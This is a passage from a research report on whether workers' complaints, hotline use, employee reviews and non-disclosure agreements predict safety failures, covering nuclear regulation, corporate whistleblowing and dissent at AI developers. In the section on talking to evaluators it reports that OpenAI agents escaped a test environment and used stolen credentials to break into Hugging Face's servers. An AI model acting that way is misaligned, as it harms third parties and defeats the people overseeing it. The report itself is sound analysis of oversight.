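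They used a regression model for counts to test whether allegations in one year predicted human performance problems in the next, controlling for the number of such problems in the first year. They also tested whether human performance problems predicted allegations the following year. The table gives the Wald statistics they reported. A value above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level.

| Years | Allegations predicting later problems | Problems predicting later allegations |
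|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2002 | 5.68 | 3.94 |
| 2002 to 2003 | 12.18 | Not reported |
| 2003 to 2004 | 10.21 | 7.64 |

Allegations therefore gave some information about the following year's problems that the previous year's problems did not. But allegations and problems seem to influence each other, and Joe and Blackwood called their analysis preliminary. They gave no effect sizes, so a regulator could not tell whether ten extra allegations meant one more problem the next year or fifty. They also did not state whether more allegations went with more problems or fewer, though they presumably meant more.

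The results may also be less statistically significant than they appear. The model assumes that counts vary about as much as counts of independent random events, but they may vary more, because one dispute can prompt several allegations and one incident can produce several recorded problems. If the true variation were three times what the model assumes, the 12.18 would fall to about 4 and none of the other values in the table would remain significant.

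A more basic difficulty is that the data on problems came from NRC inspection reports and plants' own event reports. When workers make allegations, the NRC sends inspectors, who then record more problems. Allegations could therefore predict recorded problems even if the plant were no more dangerous than other plants.

Outcomes such as reactor shutdowns depend less on inspectors' attention. *Developing Human Performance Measures* (Hallbert, Joe and colleagues, 2006) compared the same kind of human performance counts with unplanned shutdowns, unplanned power changes and the availability of safety systems. Plants with many human performance problems tended to do worse the next year, but the relationship was only marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for each plant's results the year before. They had also chosen the dividing lines between "high" and "low" partly by looking for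 the most significant results, which makes even the marginal findings look stronger than they are. The link between allegations and human error and the link between human error and shutdowns are therefore both uncertain. Morrow and colleagues' plant survey gives better evidence because it linked willingness to raise concerns directly to the next year's shutdowns.

### The 2023 effectiveness review

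McKenna's memorandum presents a larger test, in which an NRC team used data from 2007 to 2021 to check whether signs of weak culture at Column 1 plants were followed by trouble the next year. The signs included allegations and the cultural labels on inspection findings. Trouble meant a move to a worse column, an event that raised the risk of reactor damage, or a special inspection after an incident.

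The labels had the strongest relationship with trouble.

| Labels in one year | Share of plants that moved to a worse column the next year |
|---|---|
| 14 or more for human performance | 42% |
| Fewer than 14 | 18% |
| 6 or more for finding and fixing problems | 43% |
| Fewer than 6 | 17% |

The cutoffs picked out roughly the worst tenth of plants. So of 100 plants, about ten would have 14 or more human performance labels, and four of those ten would decline. About 16 of the other 90 would also decline. Plants with 14 or more labels are thus more than twice as likely to decline as the rest, but this cutoff misses four out of five declines.

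These labels mostly do not measure dissent, and they may not measure culture very well either. Inspectors attached one to about 80% of green findings every year, so the plants with many labels are mainly those with many findings. The result may show only that plants with many small faults go on to have larger ones. The same inspectorate also produces many of the findings that move a plant to a worse column. Consistent with this, the labels were more closely related to column changes than to risky events in general. For special inspections, the relationship was strongest in the group of plants just below those with the most labels or allegations.

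A 2014 NRC review found no correlation between plants' ratings and formal declarations that they had a cultural problem. At the time, four findings with the same label in a year could lead to such a declaration. That threshold may have been too low to separate weak plants from ordinary ones. Some plants may also have corrected their problems after the NRC notified them, which would make a useful warning look like a false one. McKenna's team acknowledges it cannot count the declines the program prevented.

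The team was more critical of what the NRC did with its information. All five plants that had reached Column 4 since 2006 had cultural weaknesses, and some had shown signs of them for years. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the NRC had used every option the program gave it without lasting improvement. The team thought the program's inability to get companies to act early had contributed to the decline in each case it reviewed. None of the five plants returned to Column 3 or 4 after its culture assessment. The team took this as a sign that the assessments worked, but the sample is very small, two of the plants later closed, and plants at their worst often improve anyway.

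Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, is a better example of a missed opportunity. Inspectors recorded concerns about its culture as early as 2016, but in 2015 the NRC had raised the threshold for entering Column 3 from two related white findings to three. The plant stayed in Column 2, where inspectors could not assess culture independently, until a yellow finding in 2020. McKenna's team suggested that an assessment might have prevented some of the plant's later problems. Other staff replied that the NRC had raised the threshold deliberately and that more intrusive oversight should wait for stronger evidence. Two plants that entered Column 3 under the old rule, Duane Arnold and Point Beach, had no significant cultural weaknesses and had no serious problems afterwards.

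The team also described a case in which the NRC asked a company to check whether staff in its radiation protection department were afraid. The company confirmed the problem and corrected it before the department's work declined, and inspectors later found that staff were no longer afraid. The team recommended letting inspectors assess culture at Column 2 plants and widening the procedure for investigating fear to cover all of safety culture. One option was a routine assessment every two or three years, taking 60 to 80 hours of inspection, though the Commission had rejected routine assessments in 2004.

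### Changes in 2026

The Commission has since reduced inspection. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records its January decision that several white findings will no longer move a plant into Column 3. Without the change that McKenna's team recommended for Column 2, more plants with repeated problems could avoid an independent review of their culture. Inspectors will also label findings only by broad area, not by specific cause. The new labels will show, for example, that a fault involved human performance, but not whether staff had failed to question an assumption or lacked training.

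In March the Commission approved further changes, which together with other measures cut routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing better technology and the industry's improved performance since 2000. Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* quotes the agency as expecting fewer faults to count as findings of very low significance. In its September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee also questioned whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of all its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

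Most of the cultural labels are attached to green findings, so the number of labels will probably fall whether or not plants improve. Green findings had already dropped by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC changed how it screened them, and no plant reached the revised threshold for a formal problem in human performance or in finding and fixing faults. The Commission has asked its staff to reconsider the thresholds. The staff will need new data to set them, because a cutoff of 14 labels will not identify the same plants as before.

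Allegations do not depend on inspection hours in the same way. If inspectors spend less time at plants, workers' concerns will probably make up a larger share of what the NRC learns about the plants, and a plant whose workers are afraid to contact the agency will be harder to identify.

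## Whistleblower records, hotlines and employee reviews

Employees of ordinary companies can also complain internally or to outsiders. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, companies listed in the United States have had to give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously. Many use one hotline for these reports and for complaints about harassment, theft and unsafe work. Employees can also contact a regulator or a journalist, or post an anonymous review of their employer online. Records of these reports and reviews cover far more organizations than the NRC oversees, but most research on them concerns fraud and lawsuits, and very little concerns accidents.

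### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained data on internal reports from NAVEX Global, a leading hotline provider. NAVEX withheld names and the text of the reports. The first version of their study covered more than 900 listed companies, and a later version covered nearly two million reports from about 1,000 companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. The study measured hotline use by how many employees reported, how much information they gave, and how often managers followed up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

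In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) compared this measure with material lawsuits (those large enough to matter to investors) in the following years. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use.

| Period after the hotline reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
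| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Ethical Systems gives first-year figures of 3.8% and 9.1%, which probably come from another version of the paper. The later version also linked more reports to fewer government fines.

Companies with busier hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits, which fits what researchers found about incident reports in hospitals. If the number of complaints mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, these companies would have faced more. But the differences are too small to reveal much about one company. If a company whose hotline use is one standard deviation below average would be expected to face ten material lawsuits, a similar company one standard deviation above average would be expected to face eight or nine, and luck alone could easily change either number by three.

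Stubben and Welch think that internal reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues. Good management could also explain both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes their finding that hotline use was lower at companies with rapid growth, weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings. Any of these could lead to lawsuits whether or not employees used the hotline. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, but not for everything that makes a company well run.

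Whether a hotline itself prevents problems matters less to someone choosing which companies to inspect than to a manager deciding whether to pay for one. A hotline that receives few reports could be a useful sign of bad governance even if the hotline itself prevented nothing. In that case, though, an assessor who already knew that governance was bad would learn little from the hotline.

It is also hard to tell which part of "use" matters. If managers' follow-up accounts for most of the result, an assessor should examine how companies respond to reports, as the cockpit research also suggests. The measure counted detailed reports as a sign of active use, yet Welch and Stubben (2020) found in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding litigation and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees give few details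 at first because they want to find someone they trust before telling the whole story.

Second-hand reports were also more useful than many managers assume. *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (Welch, 2020) found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate them than first-hand reports. If managers substantiated 40% of first-hand reports, they would substantiate about 59% of second-hand ones. Welch suggests that people reporting on someone else's behalf check the story first and have less reason to fear retaliation. The two kinds of report also differ in content, since first-hand reports are often minor personal complaints, such as a broken thermostat. Because managers decide what counts as substantiated, the figure may partly reflect which complaints they are willing to accept.

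Published findings differ on whether companies with busier hotlines have fewer complaints to regulators. In 2018, Stubben and Welch found no association between hotline use and these complaints. In 2020, Welch wrote that companies with busier hotlines had fewer complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces. The later article covers a much larger set of about 5,000 companies and specifies a regulator, which may explain the difference. Both findings contradict the idea that encouraging internal reports sends more people to regulators, but only the second supports treating a lack of external complaints as a sign that the internal system works.

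NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from these findings, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the study with another provider's data.

### Complaints that leave the company

Most external whistleblowers seem to report to their employer first. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that 83% of whistleblowers had already raised their concern internally. An external complaint is therefore often a sign that the company ignored or overruled an internal one.

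*Whistleblowing*, a research review by Bigus and Momsen (2023), describes a study by Kaptein in which employees who saw more unethical behaviour around them said they were less willing to report it internally and more willing to report it externally. If employees act as they say, internal reports could fall and external reports rise as unethical behaviour becomes more common.

Bigus and Momsen also summarise what Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found about companies that whistleblowers had publicly accused between 1989 and 2004. In the week after the news, their share prices fell an average of 2.8% relative to the market, or 7.3% if the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. In later years, these companies corrected their accounts more often, faced more shareholder lawsuits and performed worse than similar companies without such allegations.

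Internal reports were thus followed by fewer lawsuits and external allegations by more, so an assessor who added the two together would lose information. But the allegations may have caused some of the later trouble, since shareholders often sue after bad news and auditors who read an accusation of false accounting will look harder for errors. Kuang, Lee and Qin found that only 237 of 770 external reports of financial misconduct at listed American companies from 2004 to 2014, or 31%, were substantiated.

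People who complain externally often face retaliation. Bigus and Momsen cite a study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos of 1,168 American cases, in which more than a third of whistleblowers lost their jobs and only 21% suffered no retaliation.

Employees are an important source of information about fraud. Soltes cites a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of 216 fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, which found that employees exposed misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media did. He also cites an industry survey in which frauds uncovered through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. Even so, many of the tips came more than a year after the fraud began.

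The 216 cases include only frauds that somebody exposed. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales later studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Those companies had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which revealed frauds that might otherwise have been missed. By comparing them with other companies, the researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

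Hidden wrongdoing makes any warning sign harder to test. Suppose an assessor flags 100 companies, 30 of which are committing fraud, and investigators discover ten of those frauds. The assessor will appear to have raised 90 false alarms, although the true number is 70.

### Whether anyone answers the hotline

A hotline can be quiet because it doesn't work. Soltes tested this by asking nearly 250 companies what to do about possible misconduct. He made four inquiries to each, about manipulated financial statements, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

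He found that 20% of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a web link to the wrong page or an email address that returned his message. Some of these obstacles made it impossible to report through that channel. About 10% of the companies did not respond in a reasonable time.

This test shows how a channel works without relying on a staff survey about whether people trust it. An assessor could repeat it cheaply, and a broken line would be a clear failure whatever the reason. However, Soltes did not ask about physical hazards, so his results don't show how companies would handle a report of a faulty pressure valve.

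A prompt reply does not ensure that anyone acts on a report. At Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened about two million fake accounts to meet sales targets, many employees had reported the practice to the hotline. Soltes cites the bank's own finding that officers did not follow up. The hotline would still have passed a test of whether employees could reach it.

### Predicting misconduct from employee reviews

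Outsiders rarely see hotline records, but anyone can read Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously. Campbell and Shang (2021) argue in *Tone at the Bottom* that employees often see the conditions that produce misconduct, such as impossible sales targets, long before they can prove that anyone has broken a rule. A reviewer might complain about those conditions without considering it whistleblowing.

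Campbell and Shang looked for words that were more common in employee reviews of companies that later committed violations than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They combined the word counts into scores for each company's risk of misconduct. The words included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile", "compliance" and "strict", according to a newspaper list quoted by Good Jobs First, which compiles the violations database used in the study.

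A search through thousands of words will find some that match past violations by chance, so Campbell and Shang tested their scores on data they had not used to choose the words. The scores still helped predict violations and the size of penalties. They tended to rise before violations and fall while authorities were taking action, and they also predicted later whistleblower complaints.

In the journal version, Campbell and Shang (2022) found that adding the scores improved predictions already based on a company's size, financial performance, industry risk, press coverage, past violations and average Glassdoor rating. The scores worked best for predicting longer-term risk at companies with little history of misconduct, where the past record is least helpful. Few studies of safety climate have shown that a measure both predicts new cases and adds to the information outsiders already have.

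Zhou and Makridis found some support using a simpler measure. In *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, employees' numerical ratings helped predict financial misconduct better than conventional financial data alone.

Campbell and Shang's summary gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so an assessor cannot tell from it how many innocent companies they would have to investigate to find a guilty one.

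The scores also depend on whom the authorities catch. If investigators mostly find wrongdoing at companies with talkative staff, the model will learn the vocabulary of talkative staff and may miss companies where employees are too frightened to write anything. Small companies may have only a few reviews, so one angry former employee could change the score.

It is also unclear how well the method would predict accidents. The violations database includes workplace safety cases, but it also covers many other offences, such as discrimination and unpaid wages. Words that predict unpaid overtime may be useless for predicting an explosion. An employee who writes "strict" might be complaining about a sensible safety rule. An assessor interested in accidents would have to choose the words again using safety outcomes and test them on new workplaces.

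### Non-disclosure agreements

Employees may also leave complaints out of their reviews because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them from sharing certain information. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but some NDAs also stop people from criticising their employer, including some that AI developers have used with departing staff. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 57% of American employees definitely or probably had some kind of NDA in 2017.

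In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied what happened to Glassdoor reviews after California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the results, which were strongest in industries where NDAs are common.

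| Measure | Change after the laws |
|---|---|
| Average employer rating | Down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | Up 24% |
| Length of the "cons" section | Up about 8% |
| Length of the "pros" section | No change |
| Advice to management | Up 6% |

A 6% fall would take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Employees had probably been holding back complaints, since laws that let people discuss illegal behaviour are unlikely to have suddenly made workplaces in three states worse. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, as one would expect if they were less afraid. An earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), found that complaints to federal agencies also increased.

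Ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ones, and the gap between good and bad employers widened. NDAs had therefore inflated ratings most at the companies an assessor would most want to identify. They also make comparisons between states unreliable, because a company in a state where employees may speak freely can look worse than an equally bad company in a state where they may not. Campbell and Shang's method could have the same problem. If a new law leads employees to write about harassment they had not mentioned before, a company's risk score may rise although nothing inside it has changed.

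Some agreements also restrict what employees can tell the authorities. deHaan and colleagues cite KBR, a defence contractor. The SEC penalised KBR in 2015 over agreements that the SEC said could keep employees from reporting misconduct to regulators. Such an agreement could reduce both public reviews and official complaints, so an assessor could not use one to check the other.

### Safety complaints and later injuries

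Changes in the law provide the best evidence that protecting workers who complain can make workplaces safer. American employers could traditionally fire workers for almost any reason, including complaining about a hazard. From the 1970s, courts in many states prohibited employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Only California had adopted the underlying legal principle by 1970, but 42 states had by 1990.

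*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) uses the different dates on which states adopted this protection to compare changes in states that had adopted it with changes in states that had not. The 2022 version of the paper estimated that the protection reduced injury and illness rates by 11–13%. The effect appeared in the year after adoption and lasted several years. The spread of the protection accounted for about 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994.

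Better protection should make workers more willing to report injuries, which would raise recorded injury rates. Because the rates fell, a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the result. Employers also complied better with safety regulations, and the effect was larger where workers had unions.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from people speaking up about hazards, because the rule also protected compensation claims. Those claims cost employers money, which could have persuaded them to prevent injuries even if nobody complained about safety. Laws that state legislatures passed specifically to protect whistleblowers also seemed to reduce injuries, but those results were less consistent, and were stronger where employers faced larger penalties for retaliation.

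Two newer studies compare workplaces of the same company in different states. deHaan and colleagues studied 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020, and their estimates imply that injuries fell by about 6% there. But hours worked also fell, by about 4%, so workers had less time in which to get hurt. Subtracting one change from the other leaves a drop of only about 2.5% in injuries per hour, which could be due to chance. The NDA laws also dealt mainly with harassment and discrimination, so their effect on physical safety may have been indirect.

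In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues studied laws that protect people from lawsuits intended to silence them. Injury rates fell at workplaces in states that adopted such laws, compared with the same companies' workplaces elsewhere, and they fell more where the laws were stronger. The study measured injury rates as well as counts, so a fall in hours worked is less likely to explain the reduction.

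Together, these studies make it likely that employers prevent more injuries when workers can complain safely, but they do not show that an assessor could identify a dangerous company from its complaints.

The number of complaints can change for reasons unrelated to danger, as it seems to have done at nuclear plants during job cuts. Bigus and Momsen cite research by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos showing that workers filed more safety complaints with regulators when unemployment insurance became more generous. Losing a job would then cost them less, even if the machines were no more dangerous. deHaan and colleagues cite a study by Heese and Leonelli in which a regulator's press releases led to more tips from workers at similar facilities.

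Some employees may also post safety concerns on Glassdoor instead of contacting OSHA. deHaan and colleagues describe a study by Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti of Glassdoor reviews that mentioned safety. After such reviews, OSHA carried out fewer inspections prompted by whistleblowers, but other inspections did not decline and employers did not improve their safety measures. An assessor who counted only official complaints could therefore wrongly conclude that the workplace had become safer.

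There is very little research on whether a company's safety complaints, or complaints of retaliation for raising them, predict its later accidents. Bigus and Momsen found many studies of what happens to companies after whistleblowers allege financial misconduct, but noted a lack of similar work on worker safety and the environment. The nuclear studies come closest, but they link allegations or willingness to speak up mainly to human errors and reactor shutdowns. The studies of state laws mostly concern everyday injuries, and at Texas City such injuries were a poor guide to the danger of a major accident.

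Researchers could test more directly whether retaliation complaints predict accidents. OSHA receives thousands of these complaints each year, including some from workers who say their employer punished them for reporting a hazard. Suppose that 2,000 workplaces a year have such a complaint and that one in 1,000 similar workplaces has a serious fire or explosion the following year. Researchers would expect two accidents among the 2,000 workplaces if the complaints had no predictive value, and four if they marked a doubled risk. One year of data could not reliably distinguish the two cases, but over ten years the expected totals would be about 20 and 40. The comparison workplaces would need similar equipment and inspection histories, because otherwise the complaints might only identify places that OSHA already knew were dangerous.

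## What outsiders can now see of disagreement inside AI developers

No regulator has a record of AI workers' complaints and later outcomes like the one the NRC has for the nuclear industry. Outsiders have to infer what they can about internal disagreement from resignations, lawsuits, open letters, press reports and what the companies publish about their own procedures.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

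Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

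Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a related complaint from July 2024, when insiders said OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such disclosures, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns.

Research suggests that non-disclosure agreements conceal the most information at companies with the most to hide. A lack of public criticism from people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no criticisms.

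### Departures and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

The main cases since then differ in how well the public record supports the claim that someone raised a safety objection.

| Case | Evidence of a safety objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| xAI fires Devin Kim, September 2025 | Allegations in his lawsuit | No immediate comment |
| OpenAI fires Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026 | Press reports | OpenAI cites sexual discrimination, which she denies |
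| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | His own public statement | Two senior colleagues publicly agree with parts of it |
| OpenAI fires Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, October 2026 | Public posts before the dismissals and a letter after them | OpenAI cites mishandling of sensitive information |

Kim was an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises his lawsuit. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing but his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. He says Ba fired him just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. If a court accepts this account, a manager will have both suppressed dissent and kept the objection from reaching the top, as happened before the Challenger launch. For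 now it is one side's version, written to win a lawsuit. Outsiders learned of it only when Kim sued, nine months after his dismissal.

Beiermeister was a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her dismissal had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about why she lost her job than whether she objected. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and argue that this uncertainty itself discourages her former colleagues from speaking.

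Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to. His resignation post makes his objection public but doesn't show whether he first raised it with his managers or how they answered, so an outsider cannot classify it as overruled, suppressed or resolved.

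Earlier departures pose the same problem. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies have had high-profile resignations over safety in recent years. In October, KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) described an essay in which David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company's culture and called for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry. It also reported that OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns. The Starliner investigation similarly found both poor treatment of dissent and a cautious decision.

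### The dispute over talking to evaluators

One of the October dismissals concerned the investigation of a July 2026 incident, according to the researcher who was dismissed. A group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

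On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts online. One of them, Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

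*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives the other two accounts. Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep the written reasoning of AI models understandable to people. He says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is advocacy, but it also gives OpenAI's position.

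OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but did not describe the violations. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported the same conflicting accounts.

The public posts show that the three cared about safety and said so, but not that OpenAI fired them for it. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To find out, an investigator would have to compare these cases with how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information but had not spoken up about safety. The NRC's inspector general faced the same problem with staff who got worse ratings after filing objections, and outsiders to OpenAI have even less evidence to work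 with.

The dismissals could affect outside assessment whichever account is right. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators with such access still depend on staff being willing to talk to them. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. If so, employees may now give shorter, more cautious answers, which evaluators could easily mistake for agreement.

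Later in October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Individual members cannot compel an answer, but a House committee can, as one did to see the State Department's cable on Kabul.

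### Serving staff who object in public

Some dissent at AI companies is unusually open. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The letter is firm evidence that many insiders worry about the industry's pace, but weak evidence about any one company, because the signatories were not objecting to a particular employer's decision. Signing with so many others also takes less courage than telling a manager to stop a training run.

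After Coxon resigned, two Anthropic employees publicly supported some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

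If Marks is right, the usual relationship between rank and worry is reversed. At NASA, managers gave far lower estimates of the risk than engineers did, a sign that bad news was not reaching them. A survey of risk estimates at an AI company whose leaders are as worried as their staff might find no such gap, even if the company were taking a very large risk. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post.

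Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether to keep building AI despite a danger that both sides acknowledge. Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise get ahead. A technical panel like the NRC's could not settle that argument by examining one company's models, because the answer depends on what other companies would do.

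Hubinger and Marks evidently felt able to write what they did, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But they both lead teams, so their freedom to post does not show whether a new engineer could safely dispute a launch date.

### What companies publish about raising concerns

Since April 2024, OpenAI employees have been able to raise concerns anonymously through a hotline (OpenAI, 2026). The company's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues also go to the board's audit committee. Transformer points out a conflict of interest, because the legal team would also defend the company against a complaint. Employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. That exception matters because an employee may be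 unable to explain a danger without describing how a model works.

Anthropic also publishes a policy on how staff can report violations of its main safety framework and how the company investigates them. Google and Meta describe their reporting channels partly in codes of conduct and partly in answers to questionnaires from outside assessors. Meta says it is preparing a separate procedure for AI risks that would send reports to its chief AI officer.

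Outsiders can learn from a published whistleblowing policy what should happen after a report, but not how many people have used the channel or what happened to them. In *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, distinguishes between publishing policies and publishing outcomes, and found no major AI company that published outcomes. Companies in other industries do so more often. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

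AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders, and says a large share of them did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report internally. These accounts show that such fears exist at AI companies, but not how common they are. Koch told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a legal demand to stop.

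### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These employees may tell the authorities when the developer's activities create a specific, serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or when the developer has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern. An Illinois law, SB 315, has matching provisions.

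SB 53's protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may fall outside it. Transformer notes that an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for protected disclosures. SB 53 protects reports to authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. Those categories do not include disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, which were at the centre of Korbak's account of his dismissal.

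From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. This will be the first official count of such reports for AI developers. The figures will be anonymous and combined across companies, so readers will not be able to tell if a particular company has an unusual number of reports.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. The EU opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025. Employees have a weaker claim to protection if the danger they fear breaks no rule, as the "Right to Warn" signatories also complained.

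The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Transformer judged in December 2025 that it was unlikely to pass soon. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the pending proposals. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that is unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

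### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), includes a commitment to promote a "healthy risk culture", known as Measure 8.3. It gives seven examples of what would indicate one. Four of them concern dissent:

- Staff can clearly challenge decisions about systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.
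- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about such risks and know how to do it.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about these risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

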